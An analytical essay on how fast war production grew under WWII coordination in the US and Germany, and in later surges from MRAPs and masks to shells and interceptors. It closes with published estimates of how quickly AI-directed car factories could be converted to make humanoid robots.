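Ratings also ranked buyers without limiting how much each could take. If factories make 1,000 valves a year and each ship needs ten, shipyards can finish 100 ships a year. But if the Navy starts 150 ships with equal priority and the yards share the valves evenly, each ship gets two-thirds of the valves it needs and none can sail.

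Roosevelt created the War Production Board in January 1942, partly to sort out the ratings. Its chairman, Donald Nelson, had been a purchasing executive at the retailer Sears. The Board had too few staff to check the flood of military contracts. Nelson soon agreed to let the Army and Navy place orders without its approval, giving up the most direct way of limiting demand.

The Board first replaced the ratings with the Production Requirements Plan. Manufacturers reported their contracts and stocks, and the Board decided how much of each material each plant could buy. The plan became compulsory for about 10,000 large contractors in October 1942. The reports showed large excess stocks, but the Board had too few people to run the plan and the Army opposed it. AI planners could easily process 10,000 reports, so they could probably avoid the staffing problem, but they would still have to find out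 which reports were accurate.

### The feasibility dispute

The military's targets for 1942 and 1943 added up to more than the country could make, so no method of sharing out materials could have met them. The economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets led the effort to prove this. According to the War Production Board's minutes, Nathan chaired its Planning Committee and Kuznets, a pioneer of national income statistics, headed the section that analysed military programmes.

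*The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001) describes how their case rested on estimates of gross national product and the labour force. In outline, the method is to estimate what the country could produce with everyone at work, subtract what civilians need, and compare the remainder with the military's plans.

In January 1942 the plans for that year came to about $60 billion. Economists estimated that about $40 billion was feasible, and factories produced about a tenth more than that, still far short of the plans. On 6 October 1942 Nathan told the Board that the programmes of $115 billion for 1943 were impossible, and *Full Tide of War* puts the excess over what was feasible at about $45 billion.

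General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply services, was furious at the economists' report, according to HistoryNet. Both sides accepted that high targets could encourage effort, but Nathan's committee argued that impossible ones reduced output, because manufacturers raced ahead on the easy items and fell behind on the hard ones needed alongside them. Impossible targets also gave contractors a reason to order materials too early. Some supply officers were trying to finish goods in 1942 that would sit in storage for two years.

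After two weeks of argument, the military conceded that its goals should not be far above what the economy could produce. The Army had already been cutting its programme for 1942:

| Date in 1942 | Army supply programme for the year |
|---|---|
| 1 February | $62 billion |
| 6 April | $45 billion |
| 29 May | $38 billion |
| 1 September | $40 billion |
| 12 November | $31 billion |

The last figure was close to what the Army received. The final cut came in November, when the year was nearly over, so it mostly reflected what had already happened. Cuts to future programmes were more useful. The 1943 aircraft target, for example, rose from 88,000 to 109,000 and was then cut to 86,000.

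Kuznets and Nathan were right that the plans were impossible, but they seem to have been a little too pessimistic about what the economy could do. In 1943 the country produced $79.8 billion of munitions, war construction and new plant, valued at August 1943 costs. That is well below $115 billion and somewhat above the $70 billion implied by the official history, though the totals may not cover the same items. Targets remained too high even after the cuts. In the summer of 1943, Time reported that the Board would probably miss its munitions goal for the year, which it had already lowered from $75 billion to $65 billion. Munitions output came to $56.4 billion.

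The dispute is good evidence that a few analysts with national statistics can spot an impossible plan, but much weaker evidence of how much output the country gained by dropping it.

### The Controlled Materials Plan

Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who became a vice-chairman of the Board in September 1942, replaced the Production Requirements Plan with the simpler Controlled Materials Plan, which rationed only steel, copper and aluminium. Nearly every weapon needed at least one of these metals, so an agency that received less steel would also have to reduce its demand for engines, valves and workers.

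Eberstadt announced the plan in November 1942. It began partially in April 1943 and became compulsory in July. It worked as follows:

1. Each "claimant agency", such as the War Department, the Navy or the Maritime Commission, estimated how much of each metal it needed. The plan began with seven of these agencies, and the U.S. Naval Institute (1943) counted fourteen by August 1943.
2. The Board compared the requests with the expected supply.
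3. A committee of the Board gave each agency an allotment.
4. Each agency cut its programmes to fit.
5. The agency divided its allotment among its prime contractors. Each share came with a number that served as a ration ticket for a particular programme and month.
6. Contractors passed these numbers on to their suppliers with their orders, until the numbers reached the mills, which shipped the metal.
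7. The mills reported their shipments to the Board.
8. Anyone who cheated risked a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both.

Some manufacturers made standard goods for many buyers, so they received their allotments directly from the Board.

In the last quarter of 1943, the agencies asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel. The Board expected mills to produce 15.4 million and allotted 16.7 million, apparently to keep the mills under pressure. The agencies then passed on only 15.9 million tons to their prime contractors.

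The War Production Board's Controlled Materials Plan was less centralised than the Production Requirements Plan. The Board divided metals among agencies and left the detailed distribution to the agencies and their contractors, so it did not have to judge the needs of thousands of plants. Those needs were still hard to estimate. In January 1943, the U.S. Naval Institute noted that the Navy had difficulty working out how much copper its contracts would require.

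Components needed separate controls. From February 1943 the Board could approve delivery schedules for the scarcest parts and move orders from overloaded plants to those with spare capacity. In June it began tracing parts through the chain of suppliers to the ship or tank that would use them. It simplified this system in February 1944 because the paperwork had become unmanageable.

### What the plan added to output

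Munitions output rose from $31.6 billion in 1942 to $56.4 billion in 1943. In an influential 1951 book, Eliot Janeway credited this increase to the Controlled Materials Plan, which he wrote had "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower". Many later historians agreed.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff checked the claim against monthly figures. Munitions output had already reached 86 per cent of its wartime peak by July 1943, when the plan became compulsory. Using statistical tests, they found that growth in most types of munitions sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed around the end of 1943. Between those dates, growth sped up only in ammunition, and that was in February 1943, before the plan was in operation.

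They also found that agencies and contractors did not use all their allotments. In the third quarter of 1943, agencies passed on only 93 per cent of the carbon steel allotted to them. They would hardly have left so much unused if steel had still been very scarce. The aircraft programme was largely outside the plan's control at first, because the office that distributed its aluminium overstated its needs and did not cut production when it received less.

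Landon-Lane and Rockoff think the slow start of 1942 mostly reflected the time needed to build factories. They compare the rapid growth that followed to a gold rush, in which companies and workers responded to high profits and wages. Alcoa, the main aluminium producer, had been slow to expand in the late 1930s, but its production tripled between 1941 and 1943 once the government offered it profitable contracts with little risk.

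The timing is strong evidence that the Controlled Materials Plan deserves little credit for the growth, but it is weaker evidence against coordination in general. Metals were plentiful by mid-1943 partly because the military had cut its programmes, which was a form of coordination. Landon-Lane and Rockoff also doubt that the plan prevented a later fall in output, because a working factory can usually keep going as long as it has orders. But many production lines had orders in 1942 and still stopped for lack of materials.

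They do offer an upper limit for one industry. Output per hour in the Maritime Commission's shipyards rose by about 12 per cent between July 1943 and the production peak a few months later, and longer production runs probably explain most of that. A gain in output can be converted into time:

time gained = doubling time × log₂(1 + proportional gain in output)

American munitions output was doubling about every 14 months between 1942 and 1943. At that pace, 12 per cent more output equals a little over two months of growth.

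### German production under Speer

Germany offers a second test, because many accounts credit its wartime growth to reorganization by Albert Speer, who became armaments minister in February 1942. By July 1944 his ministry's index of armaments output had risen from 100 to 330, a doubling time of about 17 months. The usual estimates are that output tripled between January 1942 and July 1944 while the workforce grew by only 30 per cent, so output per worker more than doubled.

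Defenders of Speer's record can point to several changes that would have raised productivity. His ministry reduced the number of weapon types, limited design changes, dropped unnecessary polishing and made firms share their methods. In May 1942 the government also switched from contracts that paid a firm's costs plus a percentage to fixed-price contracts, which let efficient firms keep some of their savings. In 1946 the economist Nicholas Kaldor called Speer's administration the one great success of the German war economy.

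*Demystifying the German "armament miracle" during World War II* (Budraß, Scherner and Streb, 2005) found several faults in the index. Speer's statisticians used two months of unusually low output as the baseline, which exaggerated the later growth. They also included weapons made in occupied countries and counted repaired aircraft.

Budraß and colleagues then examined audits of seven firms that made up about half of the German aircraft industry. The aviation ministry had introduced fixed prices in 1937 and decided in 1938 to concentrate on a few aircraft types, including the Ju 88 bomber. Labour per Ju 88 fell from 100,000 hours in October 1939 to about 15,300 in August 1941, before Speer took office. Value added per worker in the seven firms grew 17.3 per cent in 1939, but only 3.5 per cent in 1942 and 3.7 per cent in 1943. The firms had also been adding machinery and workers quickly since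 before the war.

These productivity figures probably understate the gains under Speer, because they value output at current prices and aircraft were getting cheaper. By 1943 Junkers needed about 7,000 hours per Ju 88, less than half the 1941 average for the three firms with available figures. Aircraft are also an imperfect test of Speer's reforms, because the air force controlled its own production until early 1944. *The Mirage of the German Armament Miracle in World War II* (Scherner and Streb, 2016) addresses this by revising the figures for the armaments industry as a whole, and finds no break in output or productivity in 1942.

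Speer's strongest claim rests on the Fighter Staff, which his ministry and the air force formed in early 1944 to rescue aircraft production. Monthly output rose from 1,323 aircraft in February to 3,538 in September. In *The Wages of Destruction*, the historian Adam Tooze argues that earlier decisions deserve much of the credit. Even a simple fighter took six months to make, so most of the aircraft finished by July depended on materials and capacity arranged before the Fighter Staff existed. The air ministry had obtained 560,000 workers in 1943 and had started to expand engine production. Speer himself told journalists in June 1944 that he had moved capacity from tanks to aircraft.

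The Fighter Staff also drove workers harder, with a 72-hour week and violent discipline. Its factories relied heavily on forced labour, including concentration-camp prisoners. At least 20,000 people died at Flossenbürg, where prisoners made fighter parts, and at its satellite camps.

The newer research gives Speer much less credit, but standard designs, fixed prices and shared methods were still acts of coordination. They had come earlier, in 1937 and 1938, and took years to have their full effect. Bad direction also did visible harm. Heinkel's productivity fell as the government switched the company's Oranienburg plant from one product to another. In 1943 officials told the aircraft maker Henschel to prepare for a new fighter, then cancelled the change when the preparations were almost finished.

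### Which delays a planner could have avoided

The American delays can be sorted by how much a perfect planner could have reduced them. This planner would have complete information and full authority, but would have to use the builders, machines and workers of the 1940s.

| Stage | Delay a perfect planner could remove | Delay that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | Most of the slow contracting of 1940 | A few weeks to set terms |
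| Converting car plants | Companies' wait for competitors and firm orders | Making new tools |
| Design | Missing and contradictory drawings | Testing, and changes prompted by combat |
| Materials | Hoarding, early orders and conflicting priorities | Building mines, mills and smelters |
| New plants | Badly chosen sites and unneeded factories | One to six months of building, then about a year of tooling |
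| Labour | Recruits sent to the wrong plants | Training, and about a year to reach full output |

Some delays depended on when planning began. In 1939 a government board advised that the country did not need more steel or aluminium capacity. Once officials realised the mistake, planners could not avoid the time it took to build smelters, but a better forecast would have started the work sooner.

Converting the car industry raised a similar problem. Field reports that officials as well as manufacturers feared that factories would stand idle between the last car and the first military order. The government cut car production only modestly from August 1941 and stopped it completely six months later. A planner who could guarantee orders and have tools ready would have removed much of the reason to wait. Authority alone would not have been enough, since Soviet planners could order a factory to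 convert and still ran short of coal, metal and food.

### A rough estimate of the time lost

For aircraft, the avoidable delays might add up as follows:

- **Slow contracts in 1940:** two to four of the nearly five months of delay, since manufacturers could use some of that time.
- **Late conversion of car plants:** up to three months. Most of the plants needed new tools anyway.
- **Shortages and stoppages in 1942 and 1943:** one to five months, equivalent to losing between 5 and 21 per cent of potential output.
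- **Poor drawings:** up to two months. Ford and other firms did much of their redrawing while builders and toolmakers were still at work.

These delays add up to three to fourteen months, but some of them overlapped, so three to twelve is more plausible. Monthly aircraft output by weight doubled every 8.1 months between July 1940 and its peak in March 1944. If manufacturers had reached that peak three to twelve months sooner, output would have doubled every 5.9 to 7.5 months.

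A different calculation gives a similar upper limit. New assembly plants took an average of 31 months to reach full production. If the government had started them all in May 1940, when Roosevelt set his target, the average plant would have reached full production around December 1942, fifteen months before the actual peak. That is too optimistic, because the country did not have enough toolmakers to equip every plant at once, but the 31-month average already includes some avoidable delay.

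The range is a judgement and could easily be wrong by several months at either end. The stoppages are the most uncertain part, because brief interruptions at hundreds of plants could have had a very small effect or a very large one. The estimate also assumes a planner with hindsight, since nobody in May 1940 knew how large the war would become or which aircraft would be most useful.

On these figures, better coordination alone would have cut the doubling time for aircraft from eight months to six or seven. To reach two or three months, an AI-directed build-up would also have to speed up the physical work of building plants, making tools and bringing production up to full rate.

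## Testing the wartime rate against later production surges

American companies built about 80 mine-resistant vehicles in June 2007 and about 1,200 in December. Output doubled every six or seven weeks, while American aircraft output in the Second World War doubled about every ten months. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the American army set out to make seven times as many artillery shells. Four years later, output had not tripled, by the Pentagon's count. A forecast based on the wartime rate would have greatly underestimated the growth in vehicle output and greatly overestimated the growth in shell output.

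One explanation is that output of simple goods assembled from commercial parts can double within months, while output of goods that need explosives, rocket motors or specialised suppliers takes years to double, even when governments pay well and are in a hurry. Most surges since 1945 fit this explanation, but vaccine production grew faster than it predicts, and American shell production grew slowly for a different reason.

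### Goods that doubled in weeks or months

Mine-resistant vehicles (MRAPs) have a V-shaped hull that deflects the blast of a roadside bomb. Defense Secretary Robert Gates made them the Pentagon's top purchasing priority in May 2007, and their makers received the highest priority rating for scarce parts. Officials ordered several designs from several companies at once instead of waiting to find the best. The vehicles used engines, axles and transmissions that the truck industry already made in far larger numbers. Armour steel and tyres ran short, so the government allowed more foreign steel and paid suppliers to expand. The programme had cost more than $20 billion by 2009.

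The six months from June to December exclude a long delay. Marine commanders in Iraq had asked for more than 1,000 of these vehicles in February 2005, over two years before Gates acted. Production also started at a very low rate, which makes the growth look larger, as it does for the B-29's rise from three aircraft to more than a thousand.

Chinese mask production grew even faster. Before the COVID-19 epidemic, China could make about 20 million face masks a day. By 29 February 2020, just over five weeks after Wuhan locked down, the country's planning agency was reporting 116 million a day, which implies a doubling time of about two weeks. The agency also said output had risen twelvefold since 1 February, which would be a doubling every eight days. But factories had closed for the New Year holiday, so part of that growth was a return to normal, as in the Soviet aircraft plants of 1942.

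The government promised to buy any surplus masks, which removed the risk of expanding, and companies from outside the industry joined in, including BYD, a maker of cars and batteries that built its own mask-making machines. The bottleneck was melt-blown fabric, the fine plastic mesh that does the filtering, and its price rose many times over. Medical-grade N95 masks, which need more of it, made up less than 2 per cent of output at the end of February. Quality also suffered, and in March the Dutch government recalled about 600,000 Chinese masks that did not fit or filter properly.

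Ukraine's small first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a video headset, are probably the clearest case of assembly from commercial parts. By official Ukrainian figures, output rose from about 20,000 a month at the start of 2024 to about 200,000 a month a year later, doubling every 3.6 months. Small workshops could build them with soldering irons and 3D printers, using mostly Chinese motors, cameras and batteries. The government let manufacturers earn profits of up to 25 per cent and removed import duties on parts.

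Money was the main limit, because Ukrainian manufacturers could make more drones than the state could afford. Chinese export controls also made some parts harder to get. The defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million drones in 2025, roughly three times as many as in 2024. Even if it met that target, the doubling time would have lengthened to about seven and a half months. The drone counts are also a poor measure of explosives production, since soldiers often fitted the warheads separately and took many of them from existing munitions.

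The United States has started to copy this approach. *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?*, a 2026 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the army has bought 13,000 Merops interceptor drones, which cost less than $10,000 each and are already used in Ukraine. A separate $1.1 billion programme is meant to field about 340,000 small drones by the end of 2027. Ukrainian workshops could make that many in under two months at their early 2025 rate.

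### Why vaccines were fast

The rapid growth in COVID-19 vaccinations is evidence against the idea that specialised suppliers are what holds production back. Vaccine makers needed unusual lipids (the fatty molecules that enclose the active ingredient), sterile filters and disposable bags for mixing tanks, all from a small number of companies. Health services around the world gave about 4 million doses a day at the end of January 2021 and a little over 40 million a day in late June, so the daily rate doubled every month and a half. Vaccinations are an imperfect measure of production because some doses waited in storage.

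Governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the Covid-19 vaccines worked. The United States committed roughly $18 billion, so manufacturers could expand while the trials were still running. Much of the equipment had already been making other drugs.

The physical quantities were also tiny. A dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine contains 30 micrograms of active ingredient, so the three billion doses the companies made in 2021 contained only about 90 kilograms of it. An industry with few suppliers can still expand quickly if each product needs very little from them.

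American officials used emergency powers to give their own manufacturers priority for bags and filters. That helped American output, but the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, complained that it could not get the materials it needed. A plant in Baltimore contaminated about 15 million doses' worth of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, and production there stopped for months.

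### Artillery shells

A 155 mm artillery shell is one of the simplest modern weapons. One factory forges and machines a hollow steel body, and another fills it with explosive. The American army made about 14,000 shells a month when Russia invaded Ukraine and aimed for 100,000 a month by October 2025. Even at the target pace, output would double every fifteen or sixteen months, slower than total American munitions production grew between 1941 and 1944.

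Output at first came fairly close to that pace. Minadeo (2025) reported in *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* that output had reached 40,000 shells a month by the summer of 2024 but was no higher a year later.

In June 2025 the army still expected to miss its deadline by only a few months, according to Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025). The Department of War Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026) reports that output was 36,000 shells a month in March 2026. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives the inspector general's figures for each plant that makes shell bodies.

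| Plant | Monthly goal | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |

The total of 36,000 equals the output of the two Pennsylvania plants alone. Adding the Canadian plant gives about 46,000. The army's head of acquisition, Brent Ingraham, gave a figure of 56,000 (Breaking Defense, 2026), which may be capacity rather than output. The doubling time since the invasion is 36 months on the lowest count and 24 months on the highest.

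The inspector general found that steel shell bodies were the limit on production, Army Times (2026) reported. The army hopes to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, but its suppliers can forge far fewer bodies. Many people had expected explosives to be the limit. Roaten, in *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding*, reported that view from an army official around the time the Mesquite plant opened in 2024.

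The Mesquite plant cost the army $469 million and had not made one usable shell body by March 2026. To save time, the contractor, General Dynamics, bought equipment designed for an older shell and tried to adapt it. The company missed its first milestones within seven months of signing the contract in late 2022, and the army ordered work to stop in August 2025. By July 2026 the two sides had agreed that General Dynamics would finish the plant with its own money.

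The army now plans for 20,000 shell bodies a month from Mesquite and another 9,000 from new suppliers by December 2028. If the plan holds, output will reach 100,000 a month nearly seven years after the invasion, having doubled about every 29 months. The army spent $4.5 billion on these shells between February 2022 and September 2025 (Vandiver, 2026), so money was not obviously the constraint.

European governments report faster growth, but mostly in capacity. The European Union's defence commissioner said in 2025 that Europe would be able to make about 2 million shells a year by the end of that year, up from 300,000 at the time of the invasion, which implies a doubling time of 17 months. The EU promised Ukraine a million shells by March 2024 but had delivered only about half by then. It put about €500 million into ammunition production, mostly for propellant and explosives, which were Europe's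 main shortage.

The German company Rheinmetall broke ground on a shell factory at Unterlüß in February 2024 and opened it eighteen months later. New American aircraft plants of the 1940s took about as long to deliver their first aircraft. Rheinmetall plans to reach full production there in 2027.

### Interceptors and other missiles

Loidolt (2025), in *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production*, compares four missiles that the United States sent to Ukraine. Officials placed orders quickly for all of them, but production between 2022 and 2024 grew at very different rates:

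- **PAC-3 MSE**, the most advanced interceptor for the Patriot air-defence system, more than doubled, to about 550 a year.
- **GMLRS**, a guided artillery rocket, rose by 40 per cent.
- **Javelin**, an anti-tank missile, rose by 14 per cent, a pace that would take more than ten years to double output.
- **Stinger**, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, did not resume deliveries to the army. The first missiles from a May 2022 order were due in mid-2026 at the earliest.

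The PAC-3 is the most sophisticated of the four, so complexity does not explain this ranking. Loidolt attributes the PAC-3's position to the army's steady purchases. Its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, began expanding the factory in 2019, well before the invasion, and finished in late 2022. By contrast, the army had not bought a Stinger for eighteen years. Suppliers no longer made some of the parts in its seeker, the component that finds the target, and most of the people who knew how to assemble it had retired.

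Four missiles are a small sample, and their funding differed. The Pentagon spent $755 million of its Ukraine money on the PAC-3, a sum that includes buying missiles, and $78 million on expanding Javelin production. But a lack of money is unlikely to explain Stinger's long delay, which came after a $624 million contract.

Rocket motors held back all four. They have almost no civilian customers, so there is no larger industry to convert. Loidolt cites an estimate of 1,000 lower-tier suppliers. Breaking Defense (2026) found that many of the materials came from only one or two companies or had long lead times. Planners in a 1982 Pentagon exercise had concluded, for much the same reasons, that six months of emergency effort would barely increase weapons production.

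The Pentagon made much larger commitments in 2026, after the war with Iran had used up many interceptors. In July, Lockheed Martin (2026) announced a seven-year PAC-3 award, which CSIS values at up to $58.6 billion including an earlier contract. It is meant to raise capacity from about 600 interceptors a year to 2,000 by 2030, which would mean doubling roughly every 28 to 35 months. A $35 billion award in June is meant to raise output of THAAD, a longer-range interceptor, from 96 a year to 400.

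These are targets, and CSIS puts the manufacturing lead time for such weapons at 25 to 51 months. The Pentagon asked for 3,203 PAC-3s in its 2027 budget, more than five times what the factories could make in a year. It was relying on a separate spending bill, which Congress might not pass, to pay for 92 per cent of them. JINSA (2026), a national security think tank, argues that placing more orders will not by itself speed up output. In November the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, warned that the Pentagon had no overall plan linking munitions production and funding to its needs (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns*).

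There are some signs that suppliers are increasing production. In September, Giangreco (2026), in *L3Harris gets $4.7 billion deal to help boost Patriot interceptor production*, reported a large order for one of them. Three days later, Lockheed Martin said that General Motors' defence business had delivered its first PAC-3 components in less than a month. That is quick for a car company, but the slowest part to produce still limits how fast interceptors can be completed.

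Cheaper missiles might avoid some of these delays. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed an agreement for Anduril's Barracuda-500M, a low-cost cruise missile, and it expects the first 1,000 during 2027. Budget documents list a lead time of 34 months from contract to first delivery for Tomahawk cruise missiles. The Barracuda schedule is still only a plan, as Mesquite's was, so it could slip too.

### A car factory and a data centre

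*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) cites the 168-day construction of Tesla's Shanghai factory as an example of the best current practice and notes that most factories take one to two years. Reports at the time counted 168 working days from permits to a finished plant, which is about eight months, not six. Tesla broke ground in January 2019, was making trial cars by October and had shown by the end of the year that it could build 3,000 a week.

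Tesla took twelve months from groundbreaking to reach its first planned production rate, much less than the 31 months that new American aircraft plants averaged in the war. But Tesla had been making the same car in California since 2017, so it already had a working design and knew what tools it needed. Before breaking ground, it had also signed its agreement with the city in July 2018 and acquired the land that October. Local officials hurried the permits, Chinese banks lent much of the money, and many of the parts initially came from abroad.

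The other example is Colossus, the data centre that Elon Musk's xAI built in Memphis in 2024. xAI says it installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in 122 days and doubled the number in another 92. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that a supercomputer of that size would normally take three years to plan and another year to get working, and that xAI had needed 19 days.

*AI 2027* cites Huang for the claim that Musk built the data centre in about 10 per cent of the usual time, and argues that AI systems far better than Musk at managing construction could go faster still. But it takes the remark with "a massive grain of salt", and with good reason. Nvidia sold xAI the chips, so Huang was praising a major customer, and the 19 days cover only the time from the first equipment arriving to the first training run.

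The size of the speed-up depends on which periods are compared:

| xAI's time | Compared with | Share of usual time |
|---|---|---|
| 19 days of installation | Huang's one year to get a system working | 5% |
| 122 days in all | Huang's four years | 8% |
| 122 days in all | The 24 months xAI says it was first quoted | 17% |

Even the 122-day figure excludes most of the physical production. xAI moved into an empty appliance factory instead of putting up a building. Nvidia and its suppliers had already developed the chips and were mass-producing them. The local grid could not supply enough power at first, so xAI brought in mobile gas turbines and ran some of them for about a year before it had an air-pollution permit.

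Colossus therefore shows how quickly a determined company can install equipment that other companies know how to make, but it gives little evidence of how fast those companies could make more. When one buyer gets its chips early, other buyers may have to wait, just as a top priority rating in 1942 moved one order ahead of another without adding any steel. The increase from 100,000 to 200,000 chips also doubled installed equipment, which is not comparable with doubling annual output.

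### What separates the fast cases from the slow ones

The table puts the cases together. Its figures for Europe are capacity, and its vaccine figures are doses given.

| Case | Change | Months | Doubling time | Money and powers | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese masks, 2020 | 20 million to 116 million a day | 1.2 | 2 weeks | State promise to buy surplus | Filter fabric |
| American MRAPs, 2007 | 80 to 1,200 a month | 6 | 1.5 months | Over $20 billion by 2009; top priority rating | Armour steel, tyres |
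| COVID-19 vaccines, 2021 | 4 million to 40 million a day | 5 | 1.5 months | About $18 billion from the US; priority orders | Lipids, bags, filters |
| Ukrainian drones, 2024 | 20,000 to 200,000 a month | 12 | 3.6 months | State orders; duty-free parts; higher profits | Money, Chinese parts |
| European shells, 2022–25 | 300,000 to 2 million a year | 46 | 17 months | €500 million from the EU, plus national orders | Propellant, explosives |
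| PAC-3 MSE, 2022–24 | Under 275 to 550 a year | 24 | Up to 24 months | $755 million; faster contracting | Seekers, rocket motors |
| American shells, 2022–26 | 14,000 to 36,000 a month | 49 | 36 months | $4.5 billion | Steel bodies |
| GMLRS, 2022–24 | Up 40% | 24 | 49 months | Ukraine funds; multi-year orders | Rocket motors |
| Javelin, 2022–24 | Up 14% | 24 | Over 10 years | $78 million for capacity | Rocket motors, labour |
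| Stinger, from 2022 | First deliveries due mid-2026 or later | About 48 | None | $624 million | Obsolete seeker parts |
| Tesla Shanghai, 2019 | 0 to 3,000 cars a week | 12 | No baseline | Bank loans; fast permits | Imported parts |
| Colossus, 2024 | 0 to 100,000 chips installed | 4 | No baseline | Private money | Electricity |

The hypothesis mostly holds. Production of masks, MRAPs and drones doubled in less than four months, while production of anything that needed rocket motors or large amounts of explosive grew much more slowly than wartime aircraft production. But the hypothesis wrongly predicts that vaccine production would grow slowly, and it gives the wrong reason for the delay in American shell production.

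A better predictor of how fast production can grow is how much the product needs from its suppliers compared with what they already make. A thousand MRAPs a month was a small order for the truck industry, and 90 kilograms of active ingredient was a small amount for an industry that already made complex drugs. Rocket motor production has no larger industry to draw on. Fast growth also ends when orders become large compared with the supply, which is why Chinese mask makers ran short of filter fabric within weeks.

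Production also grows faster when a factory is already making the product by a method that works. PAC-3 production grew faster than Stinger production because the PAC-3 line was already running, and Tesla could copy a car it already made. Mesquite had a new building and a simple product, but its process was unproven.

The slow cases are weaker evidence about a full mobilization, because the United States never attempted one. It spent an average of about $1.25 billion a year on 155 mm shells, less than a hundredth of 1 per cent of its GDP, and did not shut down any civilian industry to free up workers or machines. A government that gave shells the priority Roosevelt gave aircraft would probably have done better, though it would still have needed time to make forging equipment and get it working.

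AI could therefore complete the first few doublings in output of a product built from motors, batteries and cameras much faster than wartime factories did. Interceptors, which some writers expect to overturn nuclear deterrence, would probably take longer. Output of the PAC-3, which is not even designed to stop intercontinental missiles, took up to two years to double although a factory expansion was already under way, and under the current plan it would not reach 2,000 a year until 2030.

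## Published estimates that start from wartime conversion

The world's car factories produce about 135 billion kilograms of vehicles a year. The same weight would make about 1.7 billion humanoid robots of 80 kilograms each, more than 25,000 times as many as manufacturers now make. Carl Shulman and Benjamin Todd reason from weight in this way, while *AI 2027* more cautiously assumes one robot for each car. All three cite the factory conversions of the Second World War as evidence that car factories could switch to making robots quickly.

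### How many robots car factories could make

In 2023, Shulman told Patel that makers of industrial robots produced hundreds of thousands of machines a year and earned tens of billions of dollars, while car makers produced over 60 million cars and earned more than $2 trillion. He said that if car factories were converted to make the same weight of robots, they could produce a billion human-sized ones a year. This estimate allows 90 kilograms per robot if a car weighs 1,500 kilograms, and it assumes that converted factories lose no capacity.

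Shulman accepted that a kilogram of high-end robot is worth more than a kilogram of car, but answered that most manufacturing wages pay for skill and judgement, which AI could supply. An untrained worker would wear a headset connected to a phone, and an AI system would watch the work and explain each step. He suggested that physical movements might be only 10 per cent of the work people now do. If AI took over the rest, the same workforce could do ten times as much physical work. It would still need machine tools and parts, and he named robot hands as probably the scarcest part. Factories make very few of them, partly because the software to control them well does not exist yet.

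Todd published his calculation in January 2025. It allows for some loss in conversion:

90 million cars × 1,500 kg = 135 billion kg a year

(135 billion kg ÷ 80 kg) × 50% ≈ 840 million robots a year

He rounds this up to a billion. The 50 per cent is an assumption, and he asks readers who know about manufacturing how realistic the conversion is.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, starts from the roughly one million cars that American factories build each month. It suggests that converting a tenth of those factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. Todd's method would give about 940,000 a month from the same factories.

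In one of the scenario's two endings, the United States and China race each other, and AI systems plan special economic zones where robot production reaches a million a month by the end of 2028. In the other, the leading American company pauses to make its AI safer, then starts buying car factories in February 2028, and planners expect a million robots a month by the middle of that year. Making a million a month would take every car factory in the United States at one robot per car, or about a tenth of them by Todd's method. The scenario does not explain the jump from 100,000 to a million, but its total includes driverless vehicles and assembly-line equipment as well as humanoids.

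A million a month is 12 million a year, roughly an eightieth of what Shulman and Todd think the world's car factories could make.

### How long the conversion would take

The published timetables rest more on judgement than on production data. Todd observes that car companies switched to making aircraft and tanks within a few years, and suggests that factories could be making a billion robots a year "perhaps in under 5 years". Shulman thinks that with AI managing every step, robots could be doing more physical work than people in less than a year.

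*AI 2027* guesses that conversion could go about five times as fast as in the war. It argues that a million superintelligences, AI systems far better than any person at every kind of thinking, could instruct each worker by phone and track every delivery from every supplier. It says that no past conversion has gone so fast and that the guess is very uncertain. It also cites the Colossus data centre, which is better evidence of fast installation than of fast manufacturing.

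The fivefold guess at least fits the scenario's own dates. American companies took about 23 months to convert a car-engine factory to aircraft engines and reach full production. A fifth of that is a little under five months, roughly the time from February to mid-2028.

A commenter on Todd's post gave separate estimates with and without advanced AI. He guessed that if people alone made robots the centre of a war effort, annual output might grow tenfold each year, from 10,000 robots to a billion in five years. With superintelligence directing the work and governments waiving red tape, he thought annual output could reach a billion within about a year.

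Todd found a further fivefold speed-up from superintelligence plausible, but he conceded that wartime producers had not quite sustained tenfold annual growth for five years. They fell far short, since that rate would have multiplied output by 100,000, while the weight of American aircraft built in a year rose 64-fold between 1939 and 1944.

Todd expects a much slower build-up if car factories prove unsuitable. Tesla's car production has more than doubled within a single year many times, and he calculates that at one doubling a year, it would take 17 years to go from 10,000 robots to a billion. Once all the car factories are in use, he takes 30 per cent a year as a lower bound on growth, a rate many large companies have sustained. At that rate, it would take almost nine years to go from one billion robots a year to the ten billion he thinks the world might eventually want. He guesses that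 superintelligence could make any of this two to ten times as fast as past experience suggests.

### Counting the doublings

Going from 10,000 to a billion robots a year is a 100,000-fold increase, or 16.6 doublings. American aircraft output doubled about every ten months. At that pace the increase would take nearly fourteen years, and at five times that pace it would take under three years.

To go from 10,000 robots to a billion in five years, robot makers would have to double output every 3.6 months. Ukrainian drone makers matched that rate in 2024, but only for a year. To reach a billion within a year of superintelligence, robot makers would have to double output about every three weeks. Chinese mask makers briefly increased output faster than that in early 2020, then ran short of filter fabric.

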